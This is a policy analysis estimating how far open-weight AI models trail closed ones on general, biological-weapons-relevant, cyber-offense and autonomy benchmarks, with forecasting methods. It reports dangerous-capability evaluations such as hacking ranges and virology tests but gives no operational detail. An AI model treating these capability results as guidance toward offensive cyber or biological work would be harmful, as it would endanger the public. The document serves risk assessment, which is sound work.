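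Kimi K3's lag is very different on WCB, where it scored 47.9%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that, and OpenAI released it on 11 December 2025, 228 days before Kimi K3's weights came out. The lag is therefore at least 7.5 months, and longer if an earlier closed model also passed 47.9%. By late June, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 68%, about 20 points above Kimi K3.

A lag of seven months or more still seems likely, but it is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. GPT-5.2 Pro refused about 16% of the questions, and counting those as wrong lowers its score to 63.2 × 0.84 = 53.1%, only five points above Kimi K3's. Reflection also used three open-weight models to mark the answers, whereas SecureBio graded the closed models separately. Differences in setup can change scores by several points. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on WCB, yet SecureBio later put GPT-5.6 Sol about nine points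 above GPT-5.5, which implies roughly 59% for GPT-5.5.

HPCT can't support even that much. The open-weight models' scores come from a version dated July 2026, three months after SecureBio tested GPT-5.5. HPCT has 100 questions, so the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about five points, and GPT-5.5 led by less than four. Reflection's comparison also leaves out Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in November.

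The VCT scores of Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's. All three models scored 52%, but Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 107 text questions from a revised version of the test, while GPT-5.5 answered 322 questions, including some about images.

VCT and HPCT also seem to track general progress poorly. Kimi K3 scored the same on the text-only VCT as Kimi K2.6, its predecessor from three months earlier. Beam came first on HPCT but eighth on MBCT. A lag calculated from a test that ranks models in such an odd order is mostly noise.

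The contrast between the MBCT and WCB results matters because the two tests bear on different thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for people with little training depends partly on routine laboratory help, which is closer to what MBCT covers. Its threshold for novel weapons concerns replacing world-leading specialists, which is closer to what WCB covers. Open-weight models may therefore be only a few months behind on the first kind of help and considerably further behind on the second. This hypothesis still needs testing, because it rests on one open-weight model and two question sets.

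There is less evidence on chemistry. OpenAI's framework groups chemical and biological weapons together, but OpenAI's tests comparing gpt-oss with o3 all covered biology, as do SecureBio's. General science exams do include chemistry, and on one of them, GPQA-Diamond, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. These scores are too close to the maximum to give a useful lag even for exam chemistry, and they don't indicate how capable either model is of helping with chemical weapons.

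### Willingness to answer

A model may be willing to answer dangerous questions without being able to answer them correctly. CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them than American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. But CAISI says the test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy". A detailed wrong answer would score as highly as an equally detailed correct one, so the result can't be used to estimate the lag.

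Refusal rates can also change while ability stays the same. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of high-risk biology requests rose by almost 30% within three months because Google added a filter to its API. Two models can also refuse at similar rates but differ widely in knowledge. On the same refusal test, Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66%, but Beam scored 37.9% on WCB and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%.

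Refusals can also distort tests of ability. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, refused more than 90% of HPCT. If SecureBio had counted those refusals as wrong answers, almost any open-weight model would have seemed to overtake it. SecureBio also calculates scores on answered questions only, and by that measure Opus 4 beat GPT-5.5 on both HPCT and MBCT. However, Opus 4 refused over half of MBCT, and the questions it answered may have been easier than the rest. If its MBCT score is taken at face value, closed models reached GPT-5.5's level on that test at least a year before Kimi K3 did.

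### Removing hazardous training data

A developer can remove dangerous material from a model's training data so that the model never learns it. This could make the biological lag longer than the general one, but only if open-weight developers filter more strictly than closed ones and the filtering works. An open-weight model might then match closed models at coding and mathematics but know much less virology, and undoing its refusals wouldn't supply the missing knowledge.

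OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is discouraging. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets and also applied a hazardous-content filter it had first used for GPT-4o. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without halving the datasets. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as expected from its general ability. Halving the data is a mild measure, though. A fact that appears in a hundred documents will probably still appear in fifty, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of removing a subject altogether.

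Stricter data removal had a clearer effect on Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data. When other researchers trained it further on such viruses, it became better at predicting sequences from human viruses it had not seen, according to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026). So the exclusion had left a gap in the model's abilities, and people with the weights and the data could narrow it. Better prediction is still some way short of being able to design a working virus.

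It isn't clear that the leading open-weight developers do much of this filtering. Reflection removed personal data and sexual content from Beam's training data, and says it will add filters for individual harms later. Beam had the highest HPCT score of the 13 models. Filtering might explain some of the long lag on WCB, but nothing published so far shows that it does.

### Biological design models

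Evo 2 also shows why lag is a poor measure for specialised biological models. Many of these models, which predict or design proteins and DNA, are open from the start. If the best model for a task is open-weight when it is released, the lag is zero, or it can't be measured because there is no closed model to compare against.

Using these tools well takes expertise, some of which a general-purpose model can provide. SecureBio tests how well language models choose and run protein-design tools in multi-step tasks. A lag measured on this kind of test would be meaningful, but GPT-5.5 refused most of the tasks, which leaves few results to compare. SecureBio also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rebuild published biological tools from the papers describing them. On average, the rebuilt versions recovered 82% of the originals' performance. Once open-weight models can do the same, keeping a tool's weights private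 will offer less protection if its methods and data are public.

### Time horizons and autonomy

METR, a research organisation that tests how well models work on their own, measures time horizons on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. It first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which can be written as

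*p*(*t*) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p*(*t*) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*, σ is the same function as in CAISI's scoring, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when *t* = *h*, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

METR's open-weight results are mostly from 2025. In a preliminary evaluation, METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the best models from late 2024. For the version of R1 that DeepSeek released on 28 May, this means a lag of roughly five to eight months.

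The most recent comparison is for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025. A reader's comment on *How far behind are open models* gives its time horizon as 58 minutes, level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had released that model on 24 February, so the lag was 8.4 months. GPT-5, then three months old, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

The 8.4-month lag falls within the 8 to 10 months that *How far behind are open models* found on private benchmarks, but it isn't independent support for that range, because METR's time horizons are one of those benchmarks. The true lag may also be shorter, because METR runs open-weight models through outside hosts, whose errors can lower the models' scores.

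A cheap model can also attempt a task several times. *louismegatron's shortform* argued that Chinese models could match the best American ones on METR's tasks by attempting each task twice, and still cost less in total. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 50%, two attempts raise the chance of success to 75%.

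But success rates vary a lot between tasks of the same length. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks have a 50% success rate, one attempt succeeds on half of all the tasks. Two attempts succeed on 1/3 + (1/3 × 0.75) = 58%, compared with 75% if every task had a 50% success rate. Even unlimited attempts would succeed on only 67%. Somebody must also recognise which attempt worked, which is easy with an automatic test but harder in open-ended work without supervision.

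As of August 2026, METR's list had no open-weight model newer than Kimi K2 Thinking. We therefore can't tell from these data whether DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 has passed GPT-5's time horizon, and the missing scores shouldn't be taken as evidence that a year-long gap remains. The old and new figures also can't be compared directly, because METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January 2026. It raised the number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. According to louismegatron, the new data included no Chinese models at the time.

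The best closed models have become too capable for the test. METR regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable, and did not consider any of its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described these abilities as getting harder to measure. This makes the current score gap hard to estimate, but the lag could still be measured by looking backward. If METR ran an open-weight model on the new tasks and found a horizon of five hours, that model could be matched to an older closed model within the test's range.

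Time horizons are only a substitute for the threshold that matters, which for OpenAI is AI's ability to improve itself. In June 2026, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for this ability. A lag on that threshold can start only after a closed model crosses it.

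## Whether the lag has narrowed since DeepSeek-R1

Whether the lag has narrowed depends on the test and on whether the comparison starts with DeepSeek-R1 or with the months after it. R1 came unusually close to the best closed models in January 2025, and on the ECI, no open-weight model released between then and August 2026 came as close. But the lag has shortened since 2025 on AISI's hacking tests and on indices from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

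### The year-long lag of 2024

In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. One of its examples, reported by TIME, was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which matched the first version of GPT-4 when it came out in July 2024, about 16 months after GPT-4's release.

Closed models were improving slowly at the time. The closed record on the ECI rose only from 126.2 in March 2023 to 128.8 in May 2024, in the scores Epoch AI used in September 2026. GPT-4 held the ECI record for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI, and no later model has held it for much more than three months.

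When the top closed score has barely risen for a long time, a gain of a point or two by open-weight models can cut the measured lag by a year. In early June 2024, the best open-weight model was Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, with a score of 125.3. The first closed model to score higher was GPT-4, so the lag was 14.8 months. Six weeks later, Llama 3.1-405B scored 129.0. The first closed model above that was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was 33 days old, so the lag fell to 1.1 months. Open-weight models had gained less than four points, but closed models had taken 15 months to make the same gain.

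Epoch AI's estimate of a one-year lag was reasonable for GPT-4's level of ability. But it is a poor baseline for claims that the lag has since shrunk to four months, because much of the difference is due to closed models improving slowly in 2023.

### What R1 changed

The reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in September 2024 could have opened another long lag, but the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced the new training method within months and let anyone download the result. Its V3 model, released on 26 December, was almost ten ECI points below OpenAI's o1. R1 followed 25 days later and was only three points below.

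The timing of R1's release made DeepSeek's lag look shorter than it was. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it could, spending little time on testing or known faults, and just before several new American models came out. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training rewards its successes, was also still cheap because nobody had scaled it up very far. Thezvi thinks DeepSeek was really about eight months behind, but had matched a few important abilities much faster.

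Other tests support the idea that R1's success was narrow. In mid-2025, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported results on WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks that *How far behind are open models* also draws on. After 11 months, no open-weight model had caught up with o1-preview on it, including R1 and its improved May 2025 version. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the commercial research firm SemiAnalysis, also found that R1 fell short of o1-preview on a set of reasoning benchmarks. The May version closed that gap, 8.5 months after o1-preview came out.

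R1 was weakest at agent tasks. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it published scores for earlier models alongside it.

| Benchmark | R1, January 2025 | R1, May 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 75.0% | 87.6% | 86.2% | 93.1% | 82.2% | 91.8% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 25.4% | 44.6% | 54.8% | 56.2% | 66.7% | 63.0% |
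| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 26.7% | 36.0% | 36.7% | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65.6% |
| Cybench (cyber) | 16.7% | 35.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 46.9% | 73.5% |

Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on the mathematics test when GPT-5 was three months old. It did not match Opus 4 on software or either cyber test, so it lagged by at least 5.5 months on those. CAISI called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. That description fits the Cybench results, where the two models tied, better than the CVE-Bench results, where Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost 14 points higher. OpenAI's gpt-oss had the best open-weight score on Cybench, 49.5%, ahead of the Chinese models.

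So by late 2025 open-weight models had improved a great deal at agent tasks since R1, and were still well behind on them.

### The estimates side by side

Several groups have measured the lag more than once, or over a long enough period to show a trend.

| Source | Period | Type of test | Lag in months | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–October 2025, then January–May 2026 | ECI, averages | 3, then 4 | Slightly longer, within the margin of error |
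| *How far behind are open models* | 2023–2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 at the end | Longer since R1 |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2023–2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 at the end | Longer since R1 |
| *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* | 2023–mid-2025 | WeirdML | More than 11, still unclosed | Not shrinking |
| yaroslavvb | December 2024–June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 9.8, then 2.2–3.4 | Shorter |
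| Raschka | January 2025–November 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 4.3, then 2.1 | Shorter since R1 |
| AISI | 2025, then mid-2026 | Cyber tasks and ranges | 6–10, then 4–7 | Shorter |
| CAISI | April, then June 2026 releases | Its own suite | 8, then 6 | Shorter, but the suite changed |
| Cloutier and colleagues | 2024–2025, then 2025–2026 | Reasoning tests, then agent tests | 8.5, then 4.8–6 | Shorter |

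The nine results are not independent. *How far behind are open models* includes WeirdML, and both Artificial Analysis series come from the same company's data. The two estimates in the last row use different benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to catch the closed model that opened each one. They conclude that the time halves with every era, but this depends on three eras that they defined afterwards and on which closed model they count from. Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, close to half the previous era's 8.5 months. Counting from GPT-5.2 instead, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, gives a lag of six months, the time GLM-5.2 needed to pass it.

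### One index and one matching rule

Calculating every lag by the same rule from one set of scores removes some of the disagreement. The next table uses the September 2026 ECI scores for most of the open-weight models that set a record. Each lag is the time between the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high and the release of the open model's weights. The score gaps are as of the day the weights came out.

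| Open-weight model | Weights available | First closed model at that level | Lag (months) | Score gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini | 3.4 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1 | 1.1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | May 2025 | o1 | 5.3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | o3 | 3.3 | 3 |
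| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | o3 | 6.7 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | o3 | 7.5 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | GPT-5 | 5.7 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.7 | 5 |

R1 looks like an exception on the ECI. The four later models from 2025 were 5.7 months behind on average, and the four from 2026 were 5.6, so the lag grew after R1 and has since stayed about the same. It has narrowed if measured from the end of 2025, when DeepSeek V3.2 was 7.5 months behind.

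The choice of start date probably explains part of AISI's result too. Its baseline is open-weight models from 2025, and R1 scored poorly on CAISI's hacking tests. R1's success in mathematics could not raise that baseline.

### Why Artificial Analysis gives a different answer

The disagreement between the ECI and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is about the tests themselves. The two indices place the same models very differently:

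- **DeepSeek V3** was 9.8 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, level with Claude 3 Opus. On the ECI it was 3.4 months behind.
- **DeepSeek V4 Pro** was 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, the shortest lag in yaroslavvb's series. It has since received an ECI of 149.2. GPT-5 was the first closed model above that, which gives a lag of 8.5 months.
- **GLM-5.2** was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.9 on the ECI.

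One index therefore shows the lag falling steeply where the other shows it rising. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* repeated yaroslavvb's calculation on the ECI before GLM-5.2 had an ECI score, and also found no sharp fall at the end.

The early peak may be partly an artefact. Yaroslavvb applied the June 2026 version of the index to every model, old and new. Its benchmarks are hard and recent, so early models all score low and their order is rather random. Yaroslavvb left out one small model from early 2024 because the index ranked it above models that were plainly stronger. DeepSeek V3 is near the low end of the scale. Its successor R1, released 25 days later, was 4.3 months behind on Raschka's similar index, so much of the fall in the lag since December 2024 may have happened between those two releases.

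The low values in 2026 probably come from the Artificial Analysis index's emphasis on agent tasks and short coding problems, which suits Chinese models. In July 2026, scaling01 fitted trend lines to both indices and found Chinese models converging on American ones by the Artificial Analysis measure but not by the ECI. Epoch AI acknowledges some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively than closed developers do, which would make its own ECI-based estimate of the lag too short. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 this way.

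The Artificial Analysis series is the least informative of these about dangerous capabilities because it measures everyday usefulness. The lag it shows for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2.2 months, is much shorter than the five months AISI measured on short hacking tasks.

### A few releases dominate every series

All of these series change abruptly whenever a strong open-weight model comes out. On 26 July 2026, GLM-5.2 still held the open-weight ECI record, and the lag had grown to 8.2 months. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights the next day, and the lag fell to 4.7 months. A trend line ending on 26 July would look quite different from one ending on 27 July.

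Kimi K3 changed expert opinion in much the same way. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated the lag at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. Thezvi put K3 at least four months behind and probably six. Both estimates were made before K3's weights were released.

K3's short lag may also reflect a one-off increase in size. K3 has almost three times as many parameters as the models from Kimi K2 to K2.6, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for it, up from $4. Thezvi doubts that Moonshot can make another jump like this soon. But the short lag continued after K3, at least on Raschka's index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro had a lag of 64 days in November.

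### Fewer months, more points

The lag can shrink while the score gap widens if closed models start improving faster. If the lag is *L* months and closed models gain *r* points a year, the score gap is roughly *r* × *L*/12.

| Pace of closed models | Lag | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year, as before reasoning models | 12 months | 6 points |
| 14 points a year, as from late 2024 to mid-2026 | 6 months | 7 points |
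| 28 points a year, as from June to November 2026 | 4 months | 9 points |

The lags in this table are round numbers for illustration, but the rates come from the ECI. The last rate is the least certain because it depends on two models. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported 169 for GPT-6 Astra and 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. The gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 was 11.5 points in five months. Epoch AI's earlier trend predicted a top score of about 168 by then, so Fable 5.2 could be an unusually good model rather than the start of a faster trend.

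These releases changed the score gap far more than the lag. Kimi K3 was five points behind the best closed model at the start of September. Astra widened the gap to about 12 points, and Fable 5.2 widened it to about 17. Epoch AI changed its scoring method that autumn, but strong models' scores moved by only about a point on average. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are newer than K3 and may score higher. To bring the gap back to five points, one of them would need to score about 169, the same as Astra.

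ECI points are easier to interpret as time horizons. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, a six-point gap means the best closed model can handle tasks about 2.3 times as long as the best open one can, and a nine-point gap means about 3.5 times as long. The rule may no longer hold at the top of the scale.

Kimi K3's score gap with the leading American models also grew on ExploitBench, from 44 points to 68, although the setups may have differed. In the joint UK and US tests of July 2026, the American models averaged 76.2% and K3 scored 32.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% for Astra.

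Thezvi sums this up as "the months are denser now". Defenders have less time before a given ability is free to download, but the closed models they can use in the meantime are further ahead of what attackers can download.

### Distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, lets a developer copy some of what a closed model can do without access to its weights. Anthropic has repeatedly reported distillation attempts that it traced to Chinese companies. In July 2026, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

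Moonshot gives a different account of K3's gains in its launch announcement. It credits changes to the model's design and training, which it says made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability. Both accounts could be true. Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when Moonshot launched K3, so copying from it could have affected the last stages of training but hardly the pretraining. This fits thezvi's view that K3's pretraining is further behind than the training that followed. Ryan Greenblatt, whom thezvi cites, put the pretraining at about eight months behind.

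If open-weight developers catch up mainly through distillation, their models should be weakest where closed models refuse to answer. The Decoder makes this argument about cyber. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so training examples collected from Claude would include few on advanced hacking. K3's failure to complete any exploits and the longer lag on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI both fit that explanation.

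Other evidence fits less well. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to American models on cyber than overall. Hacking relies on many of the same skills as ordinary programming, so a model that learned to program from Claude should have learned some hacking too. Thezvi quotes one tester who thinks K3 is simply bad at complex reasoning.

Scaling01 tried to estimate when large-scale distillation began from the speed of progress, and found that Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since sometime between August and October 2025. But scaling01 doesn't consider this a good test, because catching up is easier than leading and the index covers skills that are easy to train for. Distillation very probably shortens the lag, but nobody has shown by how much.

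### Computing power

Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open-weight models, have much less computing power than American developers. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese developers may have access to more than the share located in China, since companies can rent machines abroad. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to American export controls.

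Epoch AI's estimates of training compute show how much followers can do with less. It put Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of its figure for GPT-4 in 2023. Yet K2.5 scores 22 ECI points more than GPT-4. Compared with GPT-5, K2.5 used about one eleventh of the computing power and came within two points, less than six months later. (Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative.)

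A shortage of computing power therefore doesn't stop open-weight developers from reaching a level that closed models have already reached, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed. The shortage probably makes it harder to reach a new level first. It may also matter more now than it did at R1's release, when a small amount of reinforcement learning produced large gains.

### More training on the same base model

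GLM-5.3 shows how quickly a developer can improve a model without training a new base model. Z.ai released it two months after GLM-5.2. Z.ai built it entirely by further training GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Both models have the same design and 753 billion parameters. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* reported that GLM-5.3 did 50% better than GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's internal test of coding agents. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 had the best score of any model on CyberGym, a benchmark for exploiting software flaws.

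The gains seem to be largest in agent work. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max)とKimi K3 (Max)* compares GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3, which has almost four times as many parameters. GLM-5.3 scored 42% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, and K3 scored 13%. K3 led by 47% to 42% on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The two were nearly level overall, with 45 and 44 points.

Hacking is well suited to reinforcement learning because it is an agentic task whose results a computer can check. A developer might close much of its cyber lag in one round of such training, even while its base model remains well behind. Rare biological knowledge probably depends more on pretraining, so reinforcement learning may help less there.

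### Withholding and delaying models

The measured lag also depends on how long each side waits to release its models. In July 2026, scaling01 argued that K3 looked close to the American leaders mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic had not released their best models. Astra, released seven weeks later, supports that view because its ECI was well above that of any model public in July.

Longer release delays at closed developers don't easily explain why the lag is shorter now than when GPT-4 came out. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after finishing GPT-4's training to release it. If Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5 to the public.

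Delays in releasing weights, like those for K3 and GLM-5.3, have the opposite effect. If more open-weight developers delay release to test for dangerous capabilities, as Z.ai did, the lag will grow even if their models improve as fast as before.

Withholding a closed model narrows the public score gap immediately, but it changes the backward-looking lag only when an open-weight model reaches the withheld model's level. K3 did not reach Mythos Preview's level, so Mythos Preview's dates do not affect K3's lag. For an open-weight model that matches Mythos Preview, the lag will be 63 days longer if it is measured from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April than if it is measured from Fable 5's public release on 9 June.

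## Turning a lag into a forecast date

The simplest forecast adds the usual lag to the date a closed model first crossed a threshold. The hard part is choosing a threshold, date and lag that are consistent with each other, and judging how much the next lag could differ from earlier ones.

### The procedure

1. State the threshold as a test result. Name the test and its version, the number of runs, the success rate, the token or time budget, and whether safeguards are on. Nobody can date "can attack hardened targets", but "completes this simulated network in at least half of ten runs" has a date.
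2. Find the first closed model that crossed it, and use that model's release date. Published lags run from one release to another. Test results often appear months after the release, and counting from them would make the forecast late by the same amount.
3. Choose lags from the same domain and, if possible, the same kind of test. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months in general ability, while Barry found six to seven months on cyber. Using the general figure for a cyber threshold would bring the forecast forward by two or three months.
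4. Add the lags to the date.
5. Widen the range to allow for what the past lags can't show.
6. Multiply by the chance that a developer with a capable model releases the weights at all.

Let *T* be the date of the closed crossing and *r* the chance of release. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that a gap closes within *x* months, provided somebody releases the weights. The chance that people can download a model above the threshold by date *t* is then

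*P*(*t*) = *r* × *F*(*t* − *T*)

Short release delays belong in *F*, because past lags run to the day the weights came out and so already include any weeks a developer spent on safety tests. The factor *r* covers only models whose weights are never released, so lowering it for a two-week delay would count that delay twice.

Step 5 matters because there are so few past lags. The cyber range The Last Ones gives three: 5.7 months for Kimi K3, just under seven for GLM-5.2 and at least seven for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the next lag is equally likely to rank anywhere among the four, it has a one-in-four chance of being longer than all three past lags and the same chance of being shorter than all three. With *n* past lags, the chance that the next one falls between the shortest and the longest is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). That is 50% for three lags, and reaching 90% would require 19 lags.

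Lags measured on release day also underestimate the lag at a fixed threshold. A new open-weight model passes a range of ability levels at once, and its release-day lag applies only to the top of that range, which closed models reached last. Kimi K3's release-day lag on the ECI was 4.7 months, but closed models had reached the level just above the previous open-weight record 8.2 months before K3 did. A threshold chosen in advance could fall anywhere in such a range.

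### Adding a lag or extending a trend line

A second method mostly ignores closed models. It fits a line through the open-weight records and extends the line until it meets the threshold.

Suppose closed models gain *a* points a year and open-weight models gain *b*, and their scores on some starting day are *c* and *o*. Closed models reach level *x* after (*x* − *c*)/*a* years, and open-weight models after (*x* − *o*)/*b* years. The lag at that level is

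*L*(*x*) = (*x* − *o*)/*b* − (*x* − *c*)/*a*

Each additional point changes the lag by 1/*b* − 1/*a* years. If the two slopes are equal, the lag is the same at every level and both methods give the same date. If closed models gain 16 points a year and open-weight models 14 (illustrative figures), each point adds 1/14 − 1/16 = 0.0089 years to the lag, or about 1.1 months for every 10 points.

Suppose the lag was five months at a score of 150 and the threshold is 170. Closed models need 15 months to climb those 20 points and open-weight models need 17.1, so the lag at 170 is 7.1 months. Adding the old five-month lag to the date when closed models reach 170 would give a forecast about two months too early. Over a year and a half, the two trends move apart by only three points, which is well inside the error on a single ECI score, so the data often won't show whether the trends are parallel.

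The methods disagree much more when a closed model jumps above its trend. GPT-6 Astra's ECI is about 12 points above Kimi K3's. If open-weight models gain 14 points a year from K3's release, they will close that gap in 10.3 months, in early June 2027. Adding K3's 4.7-month lag on the same index to Astra's release date gives late January 2027, more than four months earlier.

Adding a lag assumes that open-weight developers will repeat the jump about as quickly as they matched earlier models. That is reasonable if the leaders' progress makes the followers' work easier, as when DeepSeek reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within months. Extending the open-weight trend line assumes that these developers will keep their current pace, which fits better if computing power limits them. Both conditions probably hold to some degree, so it seems better to treat the two dates as a range than to pick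 one.

The trend-line method needs open-weight scores on the test that defines the threshold, so it isn't an option if nobody has run that test on open-weight models or if those models all score zero.

### Including the gaps that are still open

Some of the gaps in a forecaster's data won't have closed yet. Leaving them out makes the forecast date too early, because short gaps close first. Counting them as if they closed today also makes the date too early, but by less.

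Kaplan and Meier published the standard remedy in 1958. Medical researchers use it for trials in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. At each time a gap closes, divide the number that close then (*d*ᵢ) by the number that had lasted at least that long and were still under observation (*n*ᵢ). The estimated share of gaps still open after *t* months is the product over all closing times up to *t*:

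*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ)

Take five gaps. Three closed after 4, 5 and 7 months, and two are still unclosed after 6 and 9.

| Month | Gaps under observation | Event | Calculation | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | One closes | 1 × 4/5 | 80% |
| 5 | 4 | One closes | 0.8 × 3/4 | 60% |
| 6 | 3 | Observation of one ends, unclosed | No change | 60% |
| 7 | 2 | One closes | 0.6 × 1/2 | 30% |
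| 9 | 1 | Observation of one ends, unclosed | No change | 30% |

The median gap is 7 months, the first month at which the share of gaps still open is 50% or less. Using only the three closed gaps gives a median of 5 months, and treating the open gaps as closed at 6 and 9 months gives a median of 6.

The gap still open after six months counts in the first two rows because it lasted through months 4 and 5. It then drops out because it provides no evidence about month 7.

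The same table can update a forecast as time passes. A new gap that is still open after six months has a 50% chance of closing by the end of month 7, because the share of gaps still open falls from 60% to 30%. The table gives no estimate of the average lag, though, because that share never reaches zero.

With only five gaps, the final estimate of 30% has a standard error of 24 percentage points under Greenwood's formula, the usual one for this error. The method also assumes that the gaps still open resemble those that have closed, except that people have watched them for less time. If closed models have recently started to make bigger jumps, the newest gaps will take longer to close than the old ones did, and the estimate will still be too early. And the gaps aren't independent, since one strong open-weight release can close several in a day.

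### The Zero Energy range

A recent cyber result illustrates the procedure for a threshold that open-weight models have not yet reached. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest cyber range.

Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, a weakly defended network where the designers planted a route for the attacker to find. Zero Energy has no planted route, so a model has to discover unintended weaknesses.

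| Model | First available | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

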